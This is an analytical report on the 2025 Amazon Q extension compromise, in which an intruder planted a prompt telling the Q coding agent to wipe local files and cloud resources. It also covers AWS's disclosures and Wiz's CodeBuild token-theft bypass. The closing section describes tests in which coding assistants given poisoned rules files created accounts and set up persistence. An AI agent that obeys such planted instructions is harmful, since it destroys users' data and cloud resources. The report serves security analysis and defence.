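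### What the attack needed in order to work

Having version 1.84.0 was not enough to put a developer's files at risk. The attack also needed the following:

- The Q command-line agent had to be installed where the extension could find it. On Windows the agent runs inside WSL, so a command issued from Windows itself would not normally have reached it.
- The user had to be signed in to the agent. According to Kiro Community, users do this through a graphical window on macOS and with the command `q login` on Linux.
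- The agent had to accept the command as the intruder had written it.
- The model had to go along with the prompt.
- For the cloud deletions, the machine had to hold credentials with permission to delete.

A developer with no cloud credentials, or with credentials that could only read, could still have lost local files.

It is unclear whether the model would have complied, since a model can decline a request even with the permission questions turned off. The intruder's wording might have made a refusal less likely, because "clean" and "near-factory state" could come from an administrator preparing a laptop for its next owner. But the intruder also openly asked for servers and user accounts to be deleted. Koi wrote as though the agent would have carried out its orders, but did not report running the prompt against Amazon's model.

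### The syntax error

AWS said on 25 July that customers had received the malicious code, but a syntax error had kept it from running. A syntax error is a mistake in how an instruction is written, such as a missing word or symbol, that keeps a computer from interpreting it. According to Toulas, AWS's first bulletin had called the code incorrectly formatted, but neither version identified the mistake.

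Amazon described the failure differently in its entry for CVE-2025-8217, the planted code's number in the public CVE catalogue. According to that entry, which NVD reproduces, the code "executes when the extension is launched" but cannot make a successful call to the Q command-line agent. The bulletin and the entry seem to conflict on whether the code executed. Both can be true if the bulletin refers to the attack as a whole and the entry to its separate steps, since the extension could run the planted code even though the code's call to the agent failed.

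The CVE entry also narrows down where the mistake could be. The build translates the extension's source into JavaScript. A syntax error in the JavaScript would normally have stopped the whole file from loading, so the planted line would never have run. If that line did run, the error was more likely in the shell command it passed on.

The planted command left out the word `chat`, which appears in the documented form. Kiro Community gives the usual form as `q chat --no-interactive --trust-all-tools`, and Kiro's *CLI commands*, a reference page for the agent's successor, lists both options under `chat`. However, no published analysis identifies the missing word as the syntax error, and AWS has not confirmed it.

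Other accounts agree that the planted code ran. Wiz wrote that the payload "ultimately failed due to a typo" but did execute on users' machines. The Stack reported that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. Toulas reported that some people had seen the code execute without doing harm. None of them named an observer or published a log.

These sightings don't show that an agent ever started. In the code that Koi published, the planted line prints "Starting..." when the command ends, even if the command failed. Security software that records every command on a machine would also have logged the attempt, with the full text of the prompt, whether or not `q` accepted it. Either trace could look alarming on a machine where nothing had been deleted.

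According to Amazon, the call to the agent never succeeded. The MITRE ATLAS entry on the incident, as copied at PromptRiskDB, nevertheless states that the extension "deployed an Amazon Q agent with the malicious prompt", and the next step describes the agent as deployed with instructions to destroy. These statements accurately describe the plan, but the evidence does not show that the agent was deployed.

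### Was the defect deliberate?

The intruder told 404 Media that they had broken the wiper on purpose. SC Media quoted their explanation that it was "designed to be defective as a warning", to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. The intruder also wanted to expose "security theater", which is protection that is only for show.

The Stack called the error "likely intentional", and the skill of the rest of the operation gives that view some support. Michael Bargury told the site that this was a sophisticated attacker who had waited for a Sunday, copied the details of a harmless commit, and studied the build scripts for a place to put the code. Somebody that careful could have tested a one-line command on their own computer before planting it, and the test would have shown them that it was broken.

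But the intruder had good reasons to claim the defect was deliberate even if it wasn't. The claim makes a failed attack look like a protest, and it might help their case if the police found them. The prompt was also more thorough than a warning needed to be. It told the agent to read the documentation, deal with errors and work until the task was complete, although simply displaying a message would have embarrassed Amazon just as much. The intruder may have planned the attack carefully and still mistyped a command.

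The intruder's messages at the time do not show whether the wiper was meant to work. According to Zenity Labs, the commit containing the prompt had the message "fix(amazonq): Shut it down", which could refer to users' machines or to Amazon's product. On 21 July, two days before the story broke, the same account posted a cryptic complaint about coding agents, in Turkish, on GitHub's community forum. Both messages fit a grudge against the product, but someone with that grudge could have planted either a working wiper or a broken one.

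Wiz called the error a typo, which implies an accident, but did not say what the typo was or how it knew. AWS has said nothing about intent. Even a full description of the error might not show whether it was deliberate, since a deliberate mistake can look accidental.

### Did any customer lose anything?

Amazon's assurances varied in scope. A spokesperson told SC Media that the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". McLaughlin, a reporter for the technology news site The Information, wrote that AWS said no customers had lost their data. AWS based the assurance in its 25 July bulletin on the syntax error, which it had found by inspecting the code.

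Corey Quinn disputed the spokesperson's account in Last Week in AWS on the day the story came out, before AWS had mentioned a syntax error. He pointed out that the agent would have logged its deletions on the victim's disk, where Amazon could not see them. To check those logs, Amazon would have had to search the temporary files on every machine with the compromised version, which it could not do. Quinn concluded that Amazon was assuming no damage had occurred because nobody had reported any.

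AWS's later explanation resolves much of this. If the command could not start the agent, no agent deleted anything and there were no logs to search for. Reading the code can establish that without any information from customers. The result should also hold widely, because AWS published a single hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for version 1.84.0, so every machine with that version had the same file and the same mistake.

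This reasoning is incomplete because whether a command works depends on the program that receives it as well as on its wording, and customers had different versions of `q` and different operating systems. AWS wrote that it had inspected the code, but not that it had tried the command on the versions in use. It also didn't name the error, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the check. Someone with a saved copy of the extension could verify the file by its hash and run it on an isolated machine, but no such test appears to be public.

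Amazon also had evidence on its own systems, not just on its customers' disks. The agent sends its requests to a model on Amazon's servers, and Amazon's CloudTrail service records actions such as the removal of a server. After Wiz reported a different CodeBuild weakness in August 2025, AWS told Wiz that it had audited build and CloudTrail logs and found that nobody else had exploited the weakness. AWS has not mentioned a similar search for the wiper prompt.

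The absence of known victims is stronger evidence that the prompt did no damage than Quinn's joke about the bear suggests. Anyone who lost their home directory or servers would probably have noticed and complained, and they would have known from the press coverage whom to blame. No report names such a person. Koi, one of Amazon's harsher critics, wrote only that nobody knew whether any user had experienced the destructive behaviour.

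The CVE record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that reads "Exploitation: none". This is weak evidence, because CISA added the note about 13 hours after Amazon published the record, and nothing in the note indicates that the agency examined customers' machines.

The prompt therefore probably didn't destroy anyone's files or cloud resources. The claim that "no customer resources were impacted" is harder to accept if developers' own computers count as resources. According to Amazon's account in the CVE entry, an intruder's code ran on those computers whenever the extension started.

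### The severity scores

Amazon scored the severity of CVE-2025-8217 under two versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The vulnerability scored 4.0 under version 3.1 and 5.1 under version 4.0, both rated "medium". NVD shows only the 5.1 and has not made its own assessment.

In the GCVE record of these scores, Amazon rated the planted code as easy to trigger, with no special privileges or user action needed. It rated the impact on the integrity of the user's system as low and the impact on confidentiality and availability as nil. Those ratings describe code that runs but achieves almost nothing. A working wiper would have a high impact on both integrity and availability, and changing only those two ratings raises the version 3.1 score from 4.0 to 7.7, in the "high" band. Amazon's scores therefore measure the payload with its defect, and don't measure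 how serious the intruder's access was.

The severity scores do not measure the CodeBuild flaw either, although The Stack and others have attached the CVE number to it. The GCVE record lists only the extension as affected and classifies the problem as "Embedded Malicious Code". AWS gave no other CVE number and no severity score in its bulletin on the flaw.

### What the same access could have delivered

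The attack was fragile because it depended on the Q command-line agent being installed and on a model following the prompt. An ordinary deletion command in place of the call to `q` would have run with the developer's rights even on machines without the agent, and no model could have refused it.

According to iTnews, the intruder made the same point, saying they could have used their access to run real wipe commands directly, install an information stealer (a program that copies passwords and keys), or establish a lasting presence on users' systems. This claim does not depend on the intruder's honesty, because the planted line could run any shell command on a developer's machine.

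A credential stealer would have been worse for Amazon's customers in one respect, because they might never have noticed it. It could have copied the cloud keys from the `.aws` directory and sent them to the attacker within seconds, leaving every file in place, so a lack of complaints would not have shown that customers were unharmed. Bargury told The Stack that the attacker could have put a backdoor, a hidden way in for later use, on every developer machine that used these AWS tools. He found it odd that somebody with such access would "use it to create a scene".

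## What did Amazon do and disclose, and was the criticism fair?

Amazon replaced the compromised extension about 31 hours after releasing it, but did not comment publicly on the incident until four days later, when it gave 404 Media a statement for a story published on 23 July. AWS posted a security bulletin that evening and explained the cause two days later.

The times below are in UTC and come from Zenity Labs, AWS's bulletins and the CVE record at GCVE.

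| Time (UTC) | Event | What a customer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon reverts the downloader and apparently changes its contribution guidelines the same day | Only what a reader of the public repository could work out from the code |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases 1.85.0 | Nothing about security |
| By 23 July | Amazon withdraws 1.84.0 | The version is missing from the marketplace, without explanation |
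| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story | The prompt, the affected version and Amazon's statement |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin | Advice to update |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS rewrites that bulletin and publishes another on CodeBuild | That customers received the code, how the intruder got in, and how to identify the bad file |
| 30 July, 00:34 | Amazon publishes the CVE record | An entry in the public vulnerability catalogue |

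### The silence after the fix

Amazon's developers evidently knew on 18 July that something was wrong. Besides removing the downloader, they seem to have changed the project's rules for outside contributions that day, according to Tom's Hardware, which did not describe the new rules. But Amazon's changelog for 1.85.0, which Anderson quoted, listed only "Miscellaneous non-user-facing changes". Amazon also removed 1.84.0 from the version history, and 404 Media found no announcement of a compromise there.

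Corey Quinn complained in Last Week in AWS on 23 July that there had been no changelog note, security advisory or CVE number. This was true at the time. McLaughlin made the same criticism after the first bulletin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, and noted that a public advisory is standard practice in the software industry. He quoted no defence from Amazon, whose spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record. A former AWS manager told him that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

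AWS dates the bulletin to 23 July, and SC Media also reported that it came out that Wednesday evening. AWSInsider dated it to 19 July, which would mean that AWS had warned customers on the day of the fix.

The delay probably made little difference to most users, because VS Code would have replaced 1.84.0 automatically. It mattered more to people who had turned off automatic updates or maintained a modified copy of the extension, since they had no reason to rush an update that Amazon described as miscellaneous. The delay also kept customers from checking their machines sooner. The prompt told the agent to log its deletions in `/tmp`, a folder that many systems empty when they restart, so a check on 18 July could have found evidence that might have been gone by 24 July.

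Amazon may have had a reason to wait, because the weakness in CodeBuild affected customers in every region and describing it before AWS had protections ready could have helped other attackers. But AWS could have warned people about 1.84.0 without describing the weakness. It did so in its first bulletin on 23 July, which did not mention CodeBuild or how anyone had obtained the credentials, and it could have published much the same text on 19 July.

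Amazon could also argue that customers had nothing to fear because a syntax error stopped the planted code from working, but this defense depends on when it found the error, which it has not disclosed. If it knew by 19 July, it could have reassured customers in a short notice. Otherwise, it left some of them with what, as far as it knew, might have been a working wiper, without telling them.

### Did Amazon act only because a reporter asked?

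Quinn went further and wrote that Amazon had learned of the problem from a reporter's questions, not its own monitoring. Amazon's developers removed the downloader more than four and a half days before 404 Media published its story. That timing doesn't show whether Quinn was right, because reporters usually contact a company before they publish, and neither Amazon nor 404 Media has said when they were first in contact.

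Two details in the story suggest that 404 Media did much of its reporting after the fix. It checked the prompt in an archived copy of version 1.84.0, which suggests that the marketplace no longer offered that version. It also found on Tuesday 22 July that the intruder's "parting gift", a GitHub link containing an insult to Amazon, still worked. Neither detail rules out an earlier call or email to Amazon.

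AWS, however, wrote that it found the misuse of the token while investigating the CodeBuild weakness that the Chinese researchers had reported. If that is right, outsiders did prompt the discovery, but they were security researchers rather than a journalist. Toulas reported that Amazon heard from researchers on 23 July, but that cannot have been the first warning, because version 1.85.0 had already been out for four days.

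Quinn was therefore probably wrong about why Amazon repaired the extension, but he had a better case about why it told the public. AWS published nothing about the compromise until its first bulletin, 11 hours after 404 Media's story. According to GCVE, Amazon did not reserve a CVE number until 25 July, so it had not taken this routine step towards a public advisory when the story appeared. Amazon may have been planning an advisory anyway, but nothing it has published shows that.

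### The statement and the "known issue"

Amazon gave several news outlets essentially the same statement. It said it had "quickly mitigated an attempt to exploit a known issue" involving two public repositories and the extension's code, and that no customer resources were affected. It also said customers could run version 1.85 "as an added precaution".

The word "attempt" understated what had happened, since the intruder had altered the code and Amazon had shipped it. The advice given to the press was also weaker than AWS's own bulletins. According to SC Media, AWS wrote on the evening of 23 July that customers must update. AWS had also told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0 before a spokesperson gave Toulas the "added precaution" wording for a 26 July update to his story. Anyone relying on the press could have thought updating was optional.

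Quinn was less fair when he quoted another part of the statement, "No further customer action is needed", as if Amazon had been addressing all its customers. The full sentence covered only the repositories for the .NET SDK and the AWS Toolkit. Amazon's wording was still confusing, because the Toolkit's repository also contains the source of the Amazon Q extension.

Quinn took "known issue" as an admission that Amazon had known about the problem and failed to fix it in time. Amazon has never said what the phrase meant. The phrase may refer to the CodeBuild weakness, which Amazon knew about by the time it gave the statement. Whether it knew before the intruder planted the code on 13 July depends on when the Chinese researchers reported the weakness, and AWS has not given that date. A report in June would support Quinn's reading, but if the report came in the week of the release, Amazon found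 the intruder's work within days and deserves some praise for speed.

AWS knew about the general danger, since its own documentation had already advised customers with public builds to limit who could trigger them. But that advice doesn't show that AWS knew a particular token could be stolen, which is what Quinn's accusation requires.

### Three versions of the bulletin

AWS published at least three versions of bulletin AWS-2025-015. In the first, from 23 July, it wrote that researchers had reported that "a potentially unapproved code modification was attempted" in the extension. It added that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users".

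But in the rest of the paragraph, AWS said it had removed the unapproved code from the codebase and released a new version, and it listed version 1.84 as affected. AWS would not have needed to remove code and replace a release unless the attempt had succeeded. A careful reader could have worked this out, but someone skimming the bulletin would probably have concluded that Amazon had stopped the change before it reached customers.

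AWSInsider and Toulas both quoted a second wording, which must have been online by the afternoon of 25 July, US Eastern time. In this version, AWS said that the researchers had reported only "a potential for unapproved code modification" and that AWS had then found the actual commit through "deeper forensic analysis". It also now said that the code was wrongly formatted and would not have worked.

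The change affects who gets credit for the discovery. The first version reads as though outsiders told AWS about the tampering. In the second, they reported a weakness, and AWS's own investigators found that someone had exploited it. The second version fits better with the CodeBuild bulletin, in which AWS described the researchers' demonstration separately from its own discovery of the intruder. If the second version is correct, Quinn's claim that "Amazon didn't detect the breach" is too strong, although Amazon detected it only after the release.

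AWS published the third version on the evening of 25 July. AWS now called the code malicious and acknowledged that it "was distributed with the extension". It said that the intruder had got in through the over-permissioned GitHub token and that the code had failed because of a syntax error. It told customers to remove all installations of 1.84.0, including modified copies. AWS had already told them in the first bulletin to update and to patch such copies, so the main change was that customers now knew the malicious code might still be on their machines.

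iTnews pointed out the difference between the first version and the third, attributing it to further investigation. That is a reasonable defence of AWS in general. Early accounts of a security incident are often incomplete, and AWS corrected this one within 48 hours, in a direction that made the company look worse.

But AWS's own sequence of events weakens the defence. In the third version, it wrote that it identified the problem with the token, then replaced the credentials and removed the code, then released 1.85.0. If this order is right, AWS knew about both the token and the malicious commit by 19 July, four days before it described the change as "attempted". AWS may have simplified the sequence, and the developers may have removed the code before anyone understood how it got there. Even so, they removed it from a version that customers were using, so AWS had no good reason to write that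 end users were unaffected without mentioning that they had received the code.

AWS also did not mark the corrections. The final page gives a publication date and one update date, but does not mention that AWS withdrew its earlier wording. The second version is still available mainly because journalists quoted it.

The timing was poor too. AWS published its fullest explanation at 6 p.m. on a Friday in Seattle, already Saturday in Europe, and The Stack reported that AWS had confirmed the attack "early Saturday". Many companies' security staff would not have read the instructions to remove the extension until after the weekend. AWS may have published as soon as the text was ready, and nothing suggests it chose the hour to avoid attention.

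### What Amazon deserves credit for

By the end of that Friday, AWS had disclosed more than its critics had been asking for two days earlier. It had identified a mistake in its own configuration and a weakness in its CodeBuild service that was present in all regions. It had also told CodeBuild customers how to avoid the same attack and what to look for in their logs, and thanked the researchers.

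Amazon also published a SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which companies could use to search for the file on their computers and internal download sites, even if someone had renamed it. The CVE record gives the same hash and links to a security advisory on the extension's GitHub page, where developers who work with the code are more likely to look than on AWS's website.

These steps had gaps. AWS cited the CVE number on 25 July, but the public CVE record appeared four days later. Amazon titled the record "Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code (VS Code) Extension". A busy security team could easily put off reviewing an entry with "inert" in its title and a medium severity score. In the bulletin, AWS told customers how to find the extension, but not how to check whether an agent had run on their machine. The bulletin did not mention `/tmp/CLEANER.LOG`, the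 log file named in the prompt, so customers had to learn about the file from the press.

### Critics who wrote before the facts were known

Quinn published his article on the day of 404 Media's story, before the first bulletin. He took the intruder's account to mean that Amazon had merged a malicious pull request, and much of his mockery was about careless reviewers. AWS's later explanation left little basis for that part of the article. His complaints about the changelog and the quiet withdrawal of 1.84.0 still hold, because they did not depend on how the code got in.

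Quinn also remarked that the intruder was talking while AWS was not, which is a good answer to the charge that he wrote too soon. Amazon could have corrected the story before it spread, but it did not mention a stolen token in the statement it gave 404 Media for the article. For the next two days, the intruder's version was the only public explanation of how the code got in.

Anderson wrote on 24 July that AWS's bulletin did not address "the key issue of how the incident was allowed to happen". That was accurate, and AWS addressed the issue the following evening. Michael Bargury's criticisms appeared in The Stack on 29 July, after both of AWS's Friday bulletins, so they were not premature.

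### The deleted evidence

Koi objected that AWS had removed the pull request that introduced the malicious code, and the discussion that might have shown how the code passed review. It argued that outsiders could therefore study the attack but not the failure that allowed it. Koi assumed that a pull request existed and that someone at Amazon reviewed it. If the intruder committed directly to `master`, as AWS says, there was no such discussion to delete.

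Bargury warned on mbgsec that evidence was disappearing fast. His firmer examples were the "stability" tag and lkmanka58's issues, account and repositories, which were all gone from GitHub.

Some of these deletions have innocent explanations. Deleting the tag prevented anyone who rebuilt version 1.84.0 from packaging the wiper again. Bargury described one of the deleted issues as too vulgar to repeat. Amazon does not control users' GitHub accounts, so either GitHub or the intruder must have removed the lkmanka58 account, which may also have deleted some of the user's posts.

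The deletions were also far from complete, and a company intent on hiding the incident would have had to remove much more. Koi could still see commit 678851b in the repository's history when it wrote its analysis. Bargury explained that GitHub keeps a commit reachable by its identifier even after somebody deletes the branch or tag that led to it. He used identifiers recorded by GH Archive to find the commits and reconstruct the attack.

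Still, Amazon could have listed what it removed and why. Without a list, outsiders can't tell routine cleanup from the removal of something embarrassing, and they can't know whether a missing pull request ever existed. Amazon presumably kept copies for its own investigators, but private copies don't help other companies learn from the attack.

### Bargury's five questions

Bargury put five questions to AWS in The Stack. AWS's bulletins already answered some of them in part.

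| Bargury's question | What AWS had published |
|---|---|
| When did the intruder steal the tokens, and where are the pull requests? | The method, but no date and no pull request |
| What permissions did the token have, and did they extend across AWS's GitHub organisation? | That the token was "inappropriately scoped" and allowed commits |
| Which repositories were vulnerable to the CodeBuild weakness, and for how long? | The two repositories whose token the intruder took |
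| What else did AWS ask GitHub to delete? | Nothing |
| How did AWS find the theft, and will it share its search queries? | General advice to check logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials |

AWS had fair reasons to withhold some of this. The pull requests probably contained working code for stealing tokens, which others could reuse against customers who had not yet changed their settings. A list of vulnerable repositories could have helped attackers find targets until AWS had secured them all. Detailed search queries can show intruders what to avoid, but these would also have helped customers who had made the same mistake with their own tokens.

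Those reasons hardly apply to the date of the theft or the old token's permissions. AWS had revoked the token, so describing its permissions would not have helped anyone use it. That information would have mattered to customers, because a token that worked across the whole organisation would have put many more AWS projects at risk. Bargury believed that the CodeBuild weakness extended well beyond the two repositories AWS named. He suggested that AWS had probably found no signs of a break-in at the others, but he also said he was seeing users who appeared to be scouting for targets.

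He also asked whether AWS had silently fixed other intrusions, since this one had become public through the press. The question is reasonable after AWS's silence from 19 to 23 July, but nobody has produced evidence of another intrusion.

### Since July 2025

AWS promised in both bulletins to add any further information it had to share. It last updated the bulletin about the extension on 25 July 2025. Amazon does not appear to have since published the post-mortem that researchers called for or answered the five questions. It revised the CVE record in October 2025, but the description is still the short account of inert code and a syntax error.

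AWS has been more specific about a later CodeBuild mistake. Its bulletin *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) named four affected repositories and explained which setting was wrong. AWS did not do the same for every repository exposed to the 2025 weakness.

The press coverage from July 2025 does not mention any inquiry by a regulator or legislature, though one could have begun later or in private. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists the incident in its public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the news, not the result of an investigation. It attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards", but AWS said a syntax error in the intruder's code prevented it.

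## Did Amazon's repairs to its build system hold?

On 25 August 2025, a month after AWS announced new protections in CodeBuild, Wiz told AWS that its researchers had bypassed them and taken over the repository of another Amazon product. Wiz had examined CodeBuild because of the Amazon Q incident. Like the July intruder, the researchers submitted a pull request and copied a GitHub token from the build's memory. But they first had to get past a filter meant to stop CodeBuild from building a stranger's code.

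### What Amazon changed in the summer of 2025

In July, AWS made tokens harder to copy from memory, but it left customers to stop automatic builds of strangers' pull requests, for example with a filter that starts builds only for trusted users. It also advised customers to remove write permissions that a project did not need.

The guide that AWS published on 31 July went further, recommending that most projects build code only after somebody with write access had pushed it to the repository. AWS acknowledged that this could be too restrictive for a popular open-source project, whose maintainers would have to merge each outside contribution before testing it. AWS also told customers to separate test builds from release builds and to restrict the network connections of builds that handle outsiders' code.

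AWS then added a less restrictive option, an approval step for pull requests. The *Amazon CodeBuild User Guide document history* dates it to 7 August. When an untrusted contributor opens a pull request, CodeBuild marks the build as failed and reports that it needs approval. A trusted contributor reviews the code and posts a comment containing the full identifier of the latest commit, and CodeBuild builds that commit. An untrusted contributor therefore can't get harmless code approved and then replace it with something else.

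CodeBuild still automatically builds pull requests from trusted contributors. By default, these are people with write access or higher, according to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*. AWS turned the approval step on by default only for new projects, so owners of older projects had to turn it on themselves.

### The filter that matched too much

CodeBuild customers can make a project's build page public, which lets anyone read its logs and settings. Wiz found seven AWS repositories with public pages, of which four were active and built pull requests:

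- the AWS SDK for JavaScript, a library for using Amazon's cloud services from JavaScript programs
- AWS Libcrypto, a cryptography library
- Amazon Corretto Crypto Provider, which supplies cryptography to Java programs
- the Registry of Open Data on AWS, a catalogue of public datasets

All four had a filter listing the GitHub account numbers of approved maintainers, so they appeared to follow AWS's advice. But Wiz noticed that vertical bars separated the numbers. CodeBuild reads the filter as a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, in which a vertical bar means "or".

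Suppose a project trusts two maintainers, whose account numbers are 123456 and 654321, so its filter is `123456|654321`. When somebody opens a pull request, CodeBuild checks that person's account number against the pattern. The number 123456 matches, as intended. But 201234569 also matches, because it contains 123456 and the pattern doesn't require the account number to begin and end there.

An exact match requires `^(123456|654321)$`, where `^` marks the start of the number and `$` marks the end. Wiz described the flaw as two missing characters. A list of several numbers also needs the parentheses, because without them the pattern would accept any number that starts with 123456 or ends with 654321.

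This was exploitable because GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence. Accounts from 2008 have five-digit numbers and recent ones have nine digits, so new numbers often contain old ones. The trusted maintainers in the four projects had six- or seven-digit numbers. One in every million new numbers ends in a particular six digits. Wiz estimated that GitHub issues about 200,000 numbers a day, so a match for a six-digit number comes up about every five days, and a match for a seven-digit number about every 50 days.

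An attacker couldn't choose a particular account number but could predict when GitHub would assign it. Wiz tracked the count and registered a large batch of automated accounts just before GitHub reached the number Wiz wanted. One of them received 226755743, which contained the number of a trusted maintainer of the JavaScript SDK. Wiz repeated this successfully for the other three repositories, but submitted a malicious pull request only to the SDK.

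### What Wiz could have done with the token

The pull request fixed a real problem in the SDK. It also added an outside package, which ran during the build and copied the token from memory. Wiz wrote that the memory protection AWS had introduced after the Amazon Q incident "overlooked this particular process".

The token belonged to aws-sdk-js-automation, an account that regularly published new versions of the SDK on GitHub. It was one of GitHub's older, "classic" tokens, with the `repo` permission and control over the repository's webhooks. Its permissions were narrower than the account's full administrative rights, but they still allowed Wiz to manage the repository's collaborators. Wiz invited one of its own accounts to become an administrator and could then push code to the main branch, approve any pull request and copy the repository's secrets.

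The same token gave administrative rights over several related repositories, including three private ones. Some of these seemed to be AWS's internal copies of the SDK. Wiz stopped there and reported the problem. It thought the filters in the other three projects could have exposed the tokens of three more GitHub accounts, one of them an AWS employee's personal account.

Wiz called the attack CodeBreach and estimated that 66% of cloud environments have the JavaScript SDK installed somewhere. The figure shows how widely a malicious release might have spread, but not how many customers would have installed it, partly because projects that stay on an older version would not have received it immediately. Wiz also did not explain how it chose the environments it counted.

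The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts, also uses the SDK. Wiz observed the Console using an 18-day-old version of the SDK in a request that included the user's credentials. Malicious code in the SDK could therefore have reached the Console within weeks, unless AWS caught it first. Wiz never tampered with a release, so it did not test this.

### Amazon's reply

AWS met Wiz on the day Wiz reported the flaw. Two days later, AWS corrected the filters and revoked the stolen token. In its bulletin of 15 January 2026, the day Wiz published its findings, AWS wrote that it had also replaced credentials and checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake. It searched its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw.

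Nobody outside AWS can repeat that search, and neither company has said how long the filters had been faulty. But the attack would have shown up as a build started by an unfamiliar account, so AWS at least knew what to look for.

AWS called the faulty filters "project-specific misconfigurations" and "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". That is a fair description of the filters, since CodeBuild applied their patterns as written, but the attack also relied on a gap in the service's own memory protection. AWS mentioned "further protections" for processes that hold credentials, but did not say that its earlier protection had missed one of them, which Wiz reported.

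CodeBuild's design also made the mistake easy. The service treats the list of maintainers' account numbers as a search pattern. Unless the customer prevents it, CodeBuild therefore trusts everybody whose account number contains a maintainer's number, which hardly any project would want.

AWS also wrote that customers did not need to act. This was true for users of the four products, because no malicious code had gone into them. But customers with their own CodeBuild projects could have made the same mistake, and later in the bulletin AWS stressed the importance of checking these filters. Near the top of its report, Wiz recommended that these customers use a separate token with minimal permissions for each project, and perhaps a dedicated GitHub account without special privileges.

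AWS added the approval step to the manual on 7 August, 18 days before Wiz's report, so the step was not a response to CodeBreach. Wiz presented it as the most notable of AWS's measures against similar attacks. Wiz didn't date its pull request, but if it came after 7 August, AWS already had a way to stop the resulting build and had not turned it on for its own SDK.

### Which repairs held?

| Weakness | In the July attack | In Wiz's test | After Wiz's report |
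|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could start a build | CodeBuild built the intruder's pull request | A filter was in place but let an untrusted account through | AWS corrected the filters |
| Code in a build could copy the token | The intruder copied it from memory | The new protection missed one process | AWS protected that process, but the token remained in memory |
| The token could change the repository | It allowed commits | It allowed Wiz to become an administrator | AWS revoked it but has not published its replacement's permissions |

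The filter is the clearest repair, because requiring an exact match blocks the same trick. But outsiders had again been able to start builds, this time through a control that AWS recommended. The copy of AWS's guide online in January 2026 shows this filter with the correct start and end markers. If the original did too, AWS was giving customers a correct pattern while four of its own projects used a faulty one.

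The excessive permissions are harder to excuse because the problem recurred with little change. AWS knew in July that a powerful token in a build environment had let somebody alter its code, and it had warned customers about such tokens. It could have found the SDK's token by reviewing its own CodeBuild projects, without discovering a subtle flaw. Although a month is a short time to replace tokens across a large company, particularly those that release systems depend on, a token limited to the permissions in AWS's guide would have prevented the takeover.

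### Why memory protection is the weaker defence

Memory protection is meant to stop the attacker's code from reading the token, but it still lets that code run. It has to cover every process that holds the token, and the first version did not. In September 2025 AWS added further protection for unprivileged builds. Wiz welcomed this but warned that it "isn't bulletproof", because an attacker able to gain higher privileges in Linux could bypass it. Preventing the build from starting keeps the attacker's code off the machine.

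In May 2026, AWS issued a bulletin about a group of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws give an attacker higher privileges, and AWS recommended installing updates as soon as they became available. The summary reproduced in Zus Health's *Severe/Critical Security Bulletins in the Last 7 Days* (2026) does not identify CodeBuild as vulnerable.

The approval step works only if a maintainer notices hostile code before approving the build. Wiz's pull request contained a useful fix and hid the attack in a new package, so a busy reviewer might have approved it. The step also does not protect against someone who has stolen a trusted contributor's account, because CodeBuild builds trusted contributors' pull requests without approval. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837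 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The campaign shows that attackers can obtain established accounts in large numbers, though it was not specific to CodeBuild.

Wiz's preference for approval is still sound, because a reviewer has a chance to stop the code before it runs. Memory protection is a useful second barrier if the reviewer makes a mistake, and limiting the token's permissions reduces the damage if both fail.

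### Changes to CodeBuild in 2026

AWS documented small changes between January and early August 2026, most of them to the software available in build environments. In April, it explained how the approval step treats custom roles in GitHub Enterprise, GitHub's product for large organisations. CodeBuild classes a custom role by its highest permission. If the role has none of the permissions CodeBuild recognises, the person holding it is treated as untrusted. AWS also corrected the name of one of the standard roles in its examples.

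On 30 June, CodeBuild began letting customers choose the Linux kernel version on a build's host machine, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "Host Kernel Selection" Feature for AWS CodeBuild* (2026). A newer kernel may fix some known flaws, but nothing links this feature to CodeBreach.

AWS was slower to fix its instructions for the filter. The April 2026 copy of AWS's *GitHub webhook events* has an example that is meant to allow builds for only one account number but lacks the start and end markers. The example was still online in late June, more than five months after AWS disclosed the flaw. A customer who replaced the placeholder with a maintainer's number would have recreated the mistake. The branch-name examples on the same page have the markers. A May copy of AWS's advice for public repositories recommends the account filter and explains that it uses a regular expression,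 but does not mention that the match needs to be exact.

On 3 August, AWS clarified which type of regular expression the filters accept and which features they do not support. The entry in the manual's history does not mention start and end markers. The history also lists no change that removes GitHub tokens from ordinary builds or turns on the approval step for older projects. AWS could have made such a change without listing it, since the history omits the memory protection AWS added in September 2025.

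## Does it matter that the payload was a prompt?

Wiz took over the repository of the JavaScript SDK, which is not an AI product, with much the same technique as the July intruder. This supports the view that the AI element of the Amazon Q incident was incidental. Matt Moore of Chainguard told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." In his view, somebody had used a leaked credential to launch a supply-chain attack, and the real faults were unmanaged credentials and poor isolation. The intruder made a similar point, saying they could have run ordinary wipe commands instead.

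The opposing view is that a prompt gives an attacker advantages a script cannot. An agent can adapt to the machine it runs on and use permissions the developer has already granted, and a prompt contains few of the commands that scanners look for.

### Adapting to the machine

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) argues that ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may stop when something unexpected happens, while an agent can work out what went wrong and try again. The article describes AIShellJack, a test system that gives a coding assistant a poisoned file of coding rules and a normal task, then records the commands the assistant runs. In these tests, assistants searched projects for sensitive files, created user accounts and set up scheduled jobs that would preserve an attacker's access.

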